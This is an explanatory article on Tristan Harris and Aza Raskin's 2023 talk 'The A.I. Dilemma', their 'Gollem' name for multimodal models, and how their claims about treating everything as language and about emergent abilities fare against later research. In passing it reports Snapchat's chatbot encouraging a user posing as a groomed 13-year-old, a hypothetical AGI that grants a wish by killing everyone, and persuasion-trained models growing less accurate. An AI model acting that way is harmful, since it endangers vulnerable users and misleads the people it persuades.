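# "Gollem-class AI": Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin's 2023 name for multimodal language models

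## The 2023 talk and the word it introduced

"Gollem-class AI" is a name for a family of AI systems, including ChatGPT, that produce text, images and sound. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin introduced it in "The A.I. Dilemma", a roughly hour-long talk recorded in San Francisco on 9 March 2023. The name is a loose acronym of "generative large language multimodal models" and a play on the golem, the clay figure of Jewish folklore that comes to life. Harris and Raskin argued that these systems gain abilities nobody built into them, and that companies were releasing them to the public too fast.

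Harris had been a design ethicist at Google, and Raskin had worked since 2017 on the Earth Species Project, which uses AI to try to decode animal communication. They co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a US nonprofit. According to How I Built This' *The peril (and promise) of AI with Tristan Harris* (2024), it began in 2018 as an effort to teach technology leaders and policymakers about the harms of social media. Its best-known work before 2023 was its part in *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix docudrama about how social media companies compete for people's attention. Steve Wozniak of Apple, who introduced the talk, said the film had reached 100 million people in 190 countries.

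Tristan Harris worried about social media before he turned to AI. In a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026), he recalled attending a conference of effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, in about 2015. He left annoyed that they worried about a hypothetical runaway AI while ignoring social media, which he regarded as a runaway AI that already existed. Then, in January 2023, people he knew inside AI companies called him. As he told The Great Simplification (2026), they said that OpenAI's GPT-4 was about to bring a large jump in capabilities and that the race between the companies was out of control. They wanted him to alert the public and the institutions in Washington. He first asked why the people who had spent years on AI safety didn't have the situation under control.

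Harris later said that he and Raskin interviewed about 100 people in the field (in the talk itself they mention "dozens and dozens" of phone calls). They turned what they heard into slides and presented them in New York, Washington and San Francisco to contacts in government, national security and the media. The public version is the San Francisco talk, which Center for Humane Technology released as the podcast episode *The AI Dilemma* (2023) on 24 March. The video followed on YouTube on 5 April and had passed 1.6 million views by 11 May, according to Center for Humane Technology's follow-up episode, *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023). OpenAI released GPT-4 five days after the recording, so Harris and Raskin were working from GPT-3, ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2.

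### The technical terms

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a lot of text to predict what comes next. Given "She put the kettle on to make some", it assigns a high probability to "tea", a lower one to "coffee" and a tiny one to "gravel". To write, it picks a likely continuation, adds it to the text and predicts again.

The network consists of layers of simple connected units, loosely inspired by nerve cells. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) explain that nobody writes rules for it by hand. Each connection has a strength, and during training an algorithm adjusts those strengths when the network makes mistakes. The adjustable numbers are the model's *parameters*. A straight line fitted to points on a graph has two, its slope and its height. Hunyuan-Large, a model that the Chinese company Tencent published in 2024,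 has 52 billion in use at a time. When Harris asked on stage what parameters were, Raskin answered that they were essentially the size of the thing.

Models process text as *tokens*, which may be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) gives the example of "carefully", which splits into "care", "ful" and "ly". OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens are roughly 75 words of ordinary English. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, performs calculations on those lists, and produces a probability for every token that might come next. Models can process other data the same way. For instance, a program can turn a picture into a sequence by cutting it into small patches.

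The *transformer*, which Google researchers published in 2017, is the network design behind most current language models. Its central mechanism, "attention", lets the model weigh how much each part of the input matters to each other part. Google Research's *Transformer* illustrates this with two sentences about an animal that did not cross a street, in one because "it" was too tired and in the other because "it" was too wide. Readers can easily tell that "it" means the animal in the first sentence and the street in the second. A program translating the sentences into French must make the same distinction, because the two nouns differ in gender. The transformer translated both sentences correctly, while Google's translation service at the time did not. A plot of the model's attention showed that the strength of the links between "it" and the two nouns changed from one sentence to the other.

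A *multimodal* model can handle more than one kind of data, unlike a model that reads and writes only text. For example, a multimodal model can take a photograph of the inside of a refrigerator and reply with a written recipe.

### The argument of the talk

The talk opens with a music video that Raskin made with AI and a story about trying to explain image generators to reporters a year earlier. The reporters nodded along, then asked which database the pictures came from. Raskin said that a mind encountering this technology stretches and then snaps back like a rubber band, and he warned the audience that this would happen to them on the way home. Harris said he felt as if it were 1944 and Robert Oppenheimer had called from inside the Manhattan Project to ask for outside help. He also quoted a survey figure on AI researchers' fear of human extinction and returned to it near the end.

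The talk then gives three rules of technology, and the rest of it depends on them. The first is that inventing a technology uncovers a new class of responsibility. Raskin said nobody needed a legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras reached the market, and the jurist Louis Brandeis then had to invent one practically from scratch. The second rule is that if the technology confers power, it starts a race. The third is that the race ends in tragedy if the competitors do not coordinate, because no single competitor can stop it.

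Harris and Raskin called social media's recommendation systems humanity's "first contact" with AI. They also called them "curation AI", because the systems only chose which post or video a person saw next. The engineers only wanted to maximise engagement, but in Harris's telling the result was addiction, shortened attention spans, polarisation and the breakdown of democracy, and humanity lost the encounter. He blamed the loss on how people had talked about the technology. They spoke of giving everyone a voice and helping small businesses find customers, while critics pointed to separate problems such as disinformation or teenage mental health. Harris thought both were right but had missed the race for attention that produced these problems together. By the time people saw it, he argued, social media was so entangled with childhood, journalism and elections that governments could hardly regulate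 it.

Harris and Raskin called generative AI the "second contact", or "creation AI". Harris described it as he had the first contact, with real benefits in front (faster writing, faster coding, scientific help), familiar worries about bias and jobs behind them, and another monster behind those. *GPTs and other gollems* (2023), an essay critical of the talk, quotes the monster's goal as "INCREASE MY CAPABILITIES AND ENTANGLE MYSELF WITH SOCIETY!" The warnings about social media had come after it was entangled with society, and Harris and Raskin wanted to warn people about generative AI before that happened again.

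Raskin attributed the change in AI to the transformer, which arrived in 2017, "slept" for about three years and began to gain momentum in 2020. He said that when he was at college, computer vision, speech recognition and image generation were separate disciplines with their own textbooks and buildings, and an advance in one did little for the others. The transformer let researchers treat nearly any data as a language, even brain scans and radio signals, so everyone's work now contributed to the same progress.

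Raskin then said that as the models grew, they suddenly gained abilities that nobody had built in, such as arithmetic, and that their makers could not say when the next one would arrive or why. He added that models had begun to generate useful training data for themselves and to make computer code run faster. He said that AI makes stronger AI, whereas nuclear weapons do not make stronger nuclear weapons.

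The last step is the race to deploy. Harris showed a chart in which Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half, and ChatGPT two months. Microsoft was adding its chatbot to the Windows 11 taskbar. Snapchat, many of whose users are teenagers, had put one at the top of the friends list they see when they open a chat. Raskin had tested it that day by posing as a 13-year-old being groomed by an adult, and the chatbot responded with encouragement and raised no alarm. Harris said that thirty people were building AI for every one working on its safety.

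They expected this to cause harms including automated cyberattacks, exponential scams and blackmail, and a general loss of the ability to tell what is real. They also thought the competition for attention would turn into a "race to intimacy", with companies vying to supply the chatbot a person confides in. Raskin imagined a program called AlphaPersuade that would learn by playing against itself, as the Go program AlphaGo had. Each player would try to get the other to say positive things about a secret topic, and with enough practice the program would become more persuasive than any human. He predicted that 2024 would be "the last human election", meaning that people would still stand for office but the side with more computing power would win.

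### The coinage

The word comes about a quarter of the way through the talk, straight after the passage on the transformer. Raskin remarked that the field was so new that it had no unified name for these systems, and offered one. He called them *generative* because they make new material, *large language* models because everything they handle is a kind of language, and *multimodal* because they handle images, text and sound in the same way. The initials are GLLMM, which the speakers pronounced "Gollem".

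Harris explained that in folklore a golem is an inanimate thing that suddenly gains capacities of its own, and he compared these with "an emergent capacity that you didn't bake into the inanimate clay". He kept the comparison quite narrow, telling no particular golem story and saying nothing at that point about golems that run amok or turn on their makers. YU Global's *Generative Multimodal Models*, a university blog post that takes up the name, connects it with the legend of Rabbi Loew and shortens it to GLMM. In the talk, Harris and Raskin soon used the word as an ordinary noun. Raskin asked how you feed your gollem when you run out of data, and they counted both Facebook's new language model and Snapchat's chatbot as gollems, although both handled only text at the time.

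When Harris introduced the word, he said he did not mean that the systems were "agentic", acting in the world independently with minds and goals of their own. He meant only that an inanimate thing had turned out to have unexpected capabilities. Within two months, the organisation's emphasis shifted. In its May podcast, the Center for Humane Technology listed "just a tool" among the myths about AI, arguing that anyone could now give GPT-4 a goal and have it make and carry out a plan in an autonomous loop.

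Harris made the other disclaimer, which covered the whole talk, before the new word was introduced. He said that they were not there to discuss the "AGI apocalypse", and asked Raskin to explain what that was. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people at most mental work.) Raskin described an AI that becomes smarter than humans across a broad range of tasks, starts to improve itself, and then grants a wish disastrously, as when somebody asks to be the richest person alive and the AI kills everyone else. He called this "a significant and real concern" but not their subject. Harris later repeated the exclusion and added chatbots, bias, AI art and job losses to it. Their subject was the race between a handful of companies to push gollems into the world.

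### What they asked for

Harris and Raskin mainly asked companies to selectively slow down the public deployment of large language models. Harris said the safety researchers they had called thought this would help most. He said it did not mean stopping research or no longer building AI, and he compared public release to above-ground nuclear testing, which governments had restricted by treaty. He also compared the models to drugs and aircraft, which manufacturers must test before selling. If engineers do not know what a system can do, he argued, society should presume it unsafe until its makers show otherwise.

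Raskin relayed two more specific proposals that others had suggested to him and Harris. One would apply the banks' "know your customer" rule to AI, so that a company would have to establish who someone is before giving them access to a new model. The other would make a developer liable for the damage if its model leaked and somebody misused it, just as a parent pays when a child breaks something in a supermarket.

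They also wanted a public debate, and took as their model *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. About 100 million Americans watched it, and the network followed it with a live panel discussion. Raskin imagined the heads of the AI companies, leading safety experts and civic figures holding a similar discussion on national television. Harris told the audience that they did not know what else needed to happen. On the YouTube page for *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Center for Humane Technology urges viewers to ask their political representatives for hearings on AI risk.

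Harris himself raised the objection that the United States would lose to China if it slowed down. He replied that he did not want that either, but that reckless deployment was more likely to cause it, because a democracy stops working when its citizens no longer share a picture of reality. Friends in the field had told him that the Chinese government considered large language models unsafe because it could not control their output, and so did not release them to its own population.

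Harris and Raskin also claimed that slower releases in the West would slow China. They said China mostly follows close behind American work, helped by openly available models. Raskin's example was the language model that Facebook had released to researchers 13 days earlier, which somebody leaked to the web forum 4chan within days. Harris said American export controls were also slowing Chinese progress, and that Western laboratories could research as fast as they liked and keep their lead, provided they released less. The May podcast returned to the question because many listeners had evidently not been persuaded. In it, the Center for Humane Technology redefined the contest as one over who can safely harness AI within their own society, and argued that the West's hurry was helping China catch up.

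## The claim that AI treats everything as language

Raskin told the audience that the transformer lets researchers "treat absolutely everything as language". In Harris and Raskin's account, a program cuts a picture into patches, lines them up, and predicts a missing patch or the next one. It does the same with short pieces of sound, and they count brain scans and DNA as languages too. This account conflates two steps that engineers often separate: turning data into a sequence that a transformer can read, and training the transformer to predict that sequence, as a language model predicts text. Many systems use only the first step, and one of the talk's own examples uses neither.

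### Turning pictures and sounds into tokens

The usual method for feeding pictures to a transformer comes from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020). The program cuts a picture into square patches. A picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. (A picture of height H and width W, cut into patches of side P, gives HW/P² patches.) Each patch has 256 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch is a list of 768 numbers. The program multiplies that list by a grid of learned numbers to get a list of the length the transformer uses, then adds another learned list that marks the patch's position. The transformer receives the 196 lists in a row, just as it would receive 196 pieces of words.

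Patches keep the calculation manageable. Attention compares every item in a sequence with every other, so processing each of the 50,176 pixels separately would take about 2.5 billion comparisons, while 196 patches take about 38,000.

This method needs a lot of training data. At the start of training, the transformer has no information that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1. Older convolutional networks slide small filters across a picture, so the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related is built into their design. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained their transformer on about 1.3 million images, it scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. It matched or beat the best convolutional networks only after training on 14 million to 300 million images.

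Their model also learned to name what was in a picture from labelled examples, rather than to predict the next patch. To predict patches the way a language model predicts text, a transformer needs a fixed list of options, and no list could hold every possible patch. Engineers therefore add a separate network, a tokenizer, that replaces pieces of the picture with entries from a limited codebook. Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, used an image codebook of about 131,000 entries, the same size as their text vocabulary, and a sound codebook of about 4,000. A single transformer then predicted the next entry, whatever kind of data it stood for, which is quite close to what Raskin described.

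Sound needs more compression. A ten-second recording at 24,000 samples a second is a string of 240,000 numbers, each with 65,536 possible values. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, shortened it with EnCodec, an existing audio compression network. EnCodec turns the ten seconds into 750 frames and describes each frame with eight codes, each from a list of 1,024. The first code gives a rough version of the sound, and each later code corrects the error that remains. A matching decoder can turn the resulting 6,000 codes (750 × 8) back into sound.

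Raskin called such pieces "micro phonemes", which is slightly inaccurate. A phoneme is a unit of speech, such as the "k" in "kettle", and it stays the same whoever is talking. The codes also carry the speaker's voice and the echo of the room, so a program can use them to copy a voice.

### The "one mega demo"

Raskin said that demonstrations which look unrelated in the news are "essentially one mega demo". Four of his and Harris's examples can be matched with particular studies, though some of the matches are only probable. The systems in those studies have less in common than he suggested.

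The system that continued a voice from three seconds of sound was probably Microsoft's VALL-E, built by Wang and colleagues, which fits Raskin's description best. The user supplies text and three seconds of someone's speech, and the program converts the text to phonemes and the speech to codes. One transformer predicts the first code of each frame from those of earlier frames, as a language model generates text. A second transformer then fills in the other seven layers of codes, predicting all the frames of a layer at once. Wang and colleagues trained both on 60,000 hours of English audiobooks read by about 7,000 people.

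The researchers tested VALL-E on speakers who were not in its training data. Native English speakers rated its copies of 40 of these voices at 4.38 out of 5 for likeness, against 4.5 for real recordings and 3.45 for the best earlier system. "You can't tell," Raskin said after playing his clip, and for short clips that was roughly right. In another set, with more varied accents, listeners found the copies as natural as the real recordings but less like the speaker (3.81 against 4.29). VALL-E also slurred, dropped or repeated some words. A speech recogniser got 5.9% of the words in its output wrong, compared with 2.2% for real speech. The successor, *VALL-E 2* (2024), matched human speech on both sets of recordings.

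The pictures reconstructed from brain scans probably came from Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto of Osaka University. They used data from four people who had looked at photographs in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow in the brain. A linear model (in effect, weighted sums of the readings) estimated a photograph's rough layout and the meaning of its caption from the scans. Takagi and Nishimoto fed both estimates to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that starts from visual noise and removes it step by step. No part of this method predicts the brain data or the picture token by token.

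In a follow-up paper, *Improving visual image reconstruction from human brain activity using latent diffusion models*, Takagi and Nishimoto (2023) reported that, on one measure, the original method's generated picture was closer to the photograph the person had seen than to a different one 74.3% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. They also found about 7% of the test photographs in Stable Diffusion's training data, but leaving those out did not change the score.

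*Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, 2024) reported a more serious problem. The researchers ran the method on another dataset, whose designers had kept the test pictures from resembling the training pictures, and the quality fell sharply. Given a scan of someone looking at a simple geometric shape, the system produced a realistic picture of something else. Takagi and Nishimoto had generated five pictures for each scan and displayed the best. When Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled the brain data until it held no information about the photographs and then picked the best of five, they still got convincing pictures. They concluded that such systems mostly sort a scan into a familiar category, and the image generator fills in the rest. An older and simpler method did well on both datasets, so reconstruction from brain scans is possible. But the study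 gives little support to Raskin's forecast that people would start decoding dreams within a couple of years.

Raskin also showed a system that he said could reconstruct an "inner monologue". This was probably the work of Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin, which *Nature Neuroscience* published in May 2023. Three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in a scanner, according to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), and the team built a separate decoder for each person. The neuroscientist Rainer Goebel explained to the Science Media Centre that a language model, GPT-1, proposes likely continuations of the text so far, and the decoder keeps those whose meaning best fits the scan. So the tokens this system predicts are English, and the brain data only helps to choose among them.

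UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* reported that the output came close to the original meaning about half the time. "I don't have my driver's license yet" came out as "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The wrong pronoun is typical. Science News' *Neuroscientists decoded people's thoughts using brain scans* quoted Huth telling reporters that the decoder "doesn't know who is doing what to whom". Raskin's example, in which a woman is knocked over, came from a test with short silent films. Goebel called this part of the study exploratory and its results "not very convincing". A decoder trained on one person failed on another, and people could defeat their own decoder by silently naming animals. Training a decoder for a new person has since become somewhat easier. *AI Brain Decoder Moves Closer to Real-World Use for People With Aphasia* (Airhart,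 2025) reported that the Texas team had cut the training time to one hour.

Harris described the Wi-Fi example as an AI with two eyes, one on a camera and one on the radio signals, that learns to manage after the camera eye closes. That is a fair summary of the method in *DensePose From WiFi* (Geng, Huang and De la Torre, 2023). The researchers used recordings from three transmitting and three receiving antennas, with video of the same scenes. An existing vision model marked the people in the video, and a new network learned to produce the same marks from the radio signals alone. The new network converts the signals into an image-like form and passes that to a convolutional network built for photographs, without using tokens or a transformer.

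The recordings covered eight people in 16 arrangements of furniture and antennas, in an office and a classroom. On a standard detection score out of 100, the Wi-Fi system got 43.5 and a camera system got 84.7. The Wi-Fi score fell to 27.3 in an arrangement the system hadn't been trained on. The Wi-Fi system also made more mistakes with unusual poses and with three or more people in the room.

Raskin said the technique worked "through walls" and that the hardware was already everywhere. Geng and colleagues reported no test with a wall between the antennas and the people. They cited earlier work on capturing a human figure through a wall, but that work used specialised radar equipment which ordinary Wi-Fi cannot replace. Because the network performed worse in unfamiliar arrangements, somebody who hacked a stranger's router in 2023 could not have expected it to work well there.

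### Whether an advance in one field is an advance in all

Raskin drew a stronger conclusion from the demonstrations, that any advance in one part of AI had become an advance in every part and the gains were "immediately multiplicative". The four studies support a weaker version, in which researchers borrowed freely across fields. Wang and colleagues took their approach from GPT-3, Takagi and Nishimoto used an off-the-shelf image generator, and Geng and colleagues reused a vision network. Most of that borrowing did not require treating anything as language.

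A harder test is to train one model on several kinds of data from the start and check whether each kind helps the others. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025) shows that such models improve with size and data along much the same curves as text-only models. This means that one training method works for all these kinds of data, but not that pictures make a model better at text.

Training on multimodal data sometimes improves a model's performance on text. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), every model trained on the same 250 billion tokens of text, and some also trained on up to 75 billion tokens of multimodal data. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks hardly changed, but the models with the extra data did clearly better on text-only questions about mazes and maps. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that models trained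 on silent video frames as well as text predicted text as well as before, or very slightly better. Adding pictures with captions made text prediction a little worse, which they attributed to the captions being unlike ordinary text.

Tong and colleagues' model also doesn't fit well with the idea that everything is language. It predicts the next token for text but generates images by diffusion, the noise-removing method that Stable Diffusion uses. It performed better on both text and images when each had some layers of its own than when they shared every layer.

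Khandelwal and colleagues found more conflict. They trained models of up to 8.3 billion parameters in 268 experiments and estimated how much each kind of data helps or harms the learning of another. In their formula, the useful amount of audio data, for example, is the actual amount multiplied by e^(v × h), where h is the share of another kind of data in the mix and v measures its effect, which is positive if it helps and negative if it harms. With invented numbers, if images made up half the mix and v were −1, the audio would count as about 61% of its actual amount. They found that text and images interfered with each other and that images interfered strongly with audio, while audio had almost no effect on the other two. They also found that extra computing power was best used mainly for a larger model when training on audio, but equally for a larger model and more data when training on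 text or images.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the teams used different architectures and different ways of representing images. None found the across-the-board multiplication that Raskin described. Training on one kind of data sometimes improves a model's performance on another, but it can also make it worse.

Robotics provides better evidence for Harris's claim. He had listed it among the fields that once needed their own methods. In *RT-2*, Brohan and colleagues (2023) took models trained on pictures and text from the web and trained them further on recordings of a robot at work, with each movement written as a string of text tokens. The models could then predict the robot's next movement as they would predict the next word. In situations absent from the robot recordings, they succeeded about 62% of the time, compared with 32% for their predecessor, RT-1. That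 is far from reliable, but progress with language and images did carry over to robotics.

### What the speakers predicted from it

Raskin argued that if AI can translate anything into anything, it can fake anything, and so 2023 would be the year that "all content-based verification breaks", meaning checks that rely on how somebody looks or sounds. He imagined a scammer who phones a child, records a few seconds of speech, and then calls the parents in the child's voice to ask for a social security number. Wang and colleagues had warned that VALL-E could help people fool voice identification. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million after a video call with faked colleagues. But in July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some banks still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity, which he called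 crazy. Raskin was right that these checks were vulnerable, but he overstated how many would fail and how soon.

The forecast that 2024 would be "the last human election" is harder to judge. Raskin expected campaigns to test synthetic messages on the whole population, and bots to spend years befriending voters to persuade them. Little of that was visible in 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and thought that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. But if 2024 was to be the last human election, later campaigns are the better test. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's campaign arm for the US Senate, published an advertisement with an AI-generated video of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer. It showed him speaking a line about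 the government shutdown that he had given to a news outlet, but never on camera. A national party body was by then openly using the technology, though this is still far from an election decided by who has more computing power.

Research has since come closer to AlphaPersuade, the imagined program that becomes a superhuman persuader by playing against itself. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it in how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The training used conversations with people, not self-play. AlphaPersuade was also predicted to become "better than any known human" at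 persuasion. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) found that a Claude model was better than paid participants at persuading quiz-takers to choose both right and wrong answers. Those participants were ordinary people, not the best persuaders alive, but the prediction looks much more plausible than it did in 2023.

The "race to intimacy" has held up best. Harris cited Replika, a chatbot sold as a friend, and Raskin cited his own test of Snapchat's chatbot. One conversation cannot show how often that chatbot encouraged a child in danger, but regulators took up the concern. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission referred to the Justice Department a complaint alleging that the chatbot posed risks to young users. By then Megan Garcia had sued another company, Character.AI, over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had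 grown attached to one of its chatbots. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025. Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) found that 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and that about half used one regularly.

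## The claim that models gain abilities nobody built in

Harris told the audience that making a gollem bigger produces a new kind of intelligence, whereas pumping more electricity through a system does not. He and Raskin supported this with graphs of model performance on arithmetic and Persian question answering, a comparison between chatbots and children, and a claim about chemistry.

### Arithmetic and Persian

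In Raskin's graphs, models from OpenAI and Google keep failing at arithmetic as they grow until, "boom", they can do it. The graphs match ones that Wei, Tay and colleagues published in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Harris also quoted the paper's statement that there are few compelling explanations for why such abilities emerge "in the way they do", but he dropped the last five words, which made the mystery sound slightly larger than it was. He credited the statement to Jeff Dean of Google, one of the paper's 16 authors.

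Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph, scores stay near the level of random guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above it, so extending the line from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise. The researchers mostly tested models by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, with no further training.

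The arithmetic test covered three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. For three-digit addition alone, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites earlier scores of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The GPT-3 family had no model between the last two sizes, so these scores can't show whether the ability would have appeared suddenly or gradually in that gap.

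Raskin said there was "no difference in the models" except their size. This was true of GPT-3, whose models all trained on 300 billion tokens, but the LaMDA model that first managed arithmetic had trained on more than twice as much text as the next smaller one. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large shared benchmark, and listed 67 as emergent. They put several simple arithmetic tasks among those that improved smoothly rather than suddenly.

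The Persian example is less accurate. Raskin said that researchers had trained a model to answer questions only in English, that at a certain size it began answering them in Persian, and that "no one knows why". Wei and colleagues describe no such training. They gave general-purpose models two worked examples and then a question. Size alone did not produce the ability. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, both failed, while Google's PaLM succeeded with 62 billion. The researchers concluded that Persian required PaLM's training data as well as its size. They suggested that PaLM did better on such tasks partly because its data contained more languages and computer code, but they did not test this.

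### The dispute over measurement

In the best-known objection, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and earns a point only if all five are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of earning the point is p⁵. As p rises steadily, p⁵ stays low at first and then climbs steeply, while the average number of wrong tokens, 5 × (1 − p), falls steadily.

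| Chance that each token is right | Answers entirely right | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 4 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

The model in the first two rows has improved a lot, but its score has hardly moved. After that, the score shoots up. The last column falls steadily throughout. (Tokens in a real answer are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, so this is an approximation.)

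Schaeffer and his colleagues used two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition to test whether GPT-3's apparent jumps in ability came from the way its answers were scored. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly as the models got larger. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the small models did slightly better than chance. They also examined the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench. More than 92% appeared under just two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving full marks if the model rates the correct option most likely and nothing otherwise. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that bigger models perform better, but that there was no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts".

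Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six emergent tasks, they found that smaller models were already assigning higher probabilities to the correct answers while their scores stayed flat. But they thought a lack of partial credit didn't fully explain the jumps, because scores on some tasks jumped even under rules that gave it.

Other researchers raised further objections in Quanta Magazine's article on the dispute, *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* Wei said that in arithmetic, only the right answer matters. Berti and colleagues give an example that supports him: a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University pointed out that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict which scores would jump, or when, so the abilities were still unpredictable in that sense.

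Later experiments found jumps that smoother scoring did not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through training. On two exam-style benchmarks, performance stayed flat until the model's error in predicting ordinary text fell below a certain level, and then performance rose. The jump remained when the researchers used a smoother score, the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The threshold was about the same for models of different sizes, so performance depended more on how well a model had learned to predict text than on its number of parameters.

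Berti and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Zhao and colleagues that may explain why the two camps see different results. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size, varying only the random starting point. Near the critical size, some runs learned the task and others failed, with few in between. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. A laboratory that trains one expensive model at each size sees only one outcome per size, and may see a sudden jump where the chance of success was rising gradually. By contrast, Sun and Wang (2025), also described by Berti and colleagues, compared thousands of public models on 12 benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them.

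*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers still can't generally say which jumps reflect a real change in a model's internals. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports one candidate, where several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, shifted at the same moment.

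Harris and Raskin's argument depends less on whether abilities appear suddenly than on whether a company can know what its next model will do. Smooth curves would help a company predict this, but only for abilities that somebody has thought to measure. Wei and colleagues wrote that researchers probably did not know the full range of tasks that existing models could perform, and Schaeffer and colleagues' objection does not refute this. The claim that "no one can actually predict when that'll happen" was too strong for arithmetic but reasonable for abilities that nobody was tracking.

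### Theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants, including beliefs that are false. Raskin said that GPT had no theory of mind in 2018, had reached the "strategy level" of a seven-year-old by January 2022, and had almost reached that of a nine-year-old by November. He called it "really creepy" that people had discovered this only the month before he spoke.

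The figures come from a preprint by the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023). Kosinski used two kinds of story that psychologists use with children. In one, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. The model has to complete sentences about what is in the bag and what Sam believes is in it. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box, and the model has to predict where John will look. Research assistants wrote 40 new stories so that the models could not have memorised them. To pass a story, a model had to complete six sentences correctly, three for the original and three for a version with the two objects or places swapped.

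The January 2022 version of GPT-3 passed 70% of the stories and the November version passed 93%. Kosinski matched these scores to the averages for seven- and nine-year-olds, respectively. Raskin and Harris reported the numbers correctly, but "strategy level" was their own interpretation. Predicting where John will look for his cat is very different from manipulating him. They also agreed that the ability had been "out for two years" before anyone noticed, but the November version, which had the nine-year-old's score, had been public for about three months. Later in March, Kosinski revised the preprint and compared that version with seven-year-olds instead.

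Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, had already shown that the result was fragile. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), he made small changes to Kosinski's stories that should have changed the answer. When the bag was transparent, the November model still completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate", at a probability of 95%. The probability was 98% when Sam could not read, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. The model also predicted that Mark would think the cat was still in the basket, although he had moved it himself.

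Kosinski had argued that people must either accept that the models had theory of mind or admit that the tests do not measure it. Ullman rejected that choice, arguing that a test can work for children and still mislead about a machine, which may reach the answer in a way no child would. He gave the example of a program that gets 100 small multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261. Its average score would be over 99%, but the one failure suggests that it never learned to multiply.

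Kosinski then made the test much stricter, adding stories in which the character's belief is true because, for example, she has looked in the bag. A model now had to complete 16 sentences correctly to pass one task. The November 2022 model's score fell from 93% to 20%, and GPT-4 passed 75% of the tasks, about the level of a six-year-old. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), the version published in *PNAS*, gives the same figures. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) still repeats the earlier comparison to a nine-year-old.

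All-or-nothing scoring also affects these numbers. If a model's answers for the 16 sentences in each task were independent, it would need to get about 90% of sentences right to pass 20% of the tasks, and about 98% right to pass 75%. The answers are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. But the gap between the two models may be smaller than it looks, and a 20% pass rate does not mean the older model got most of the sentences wrong.

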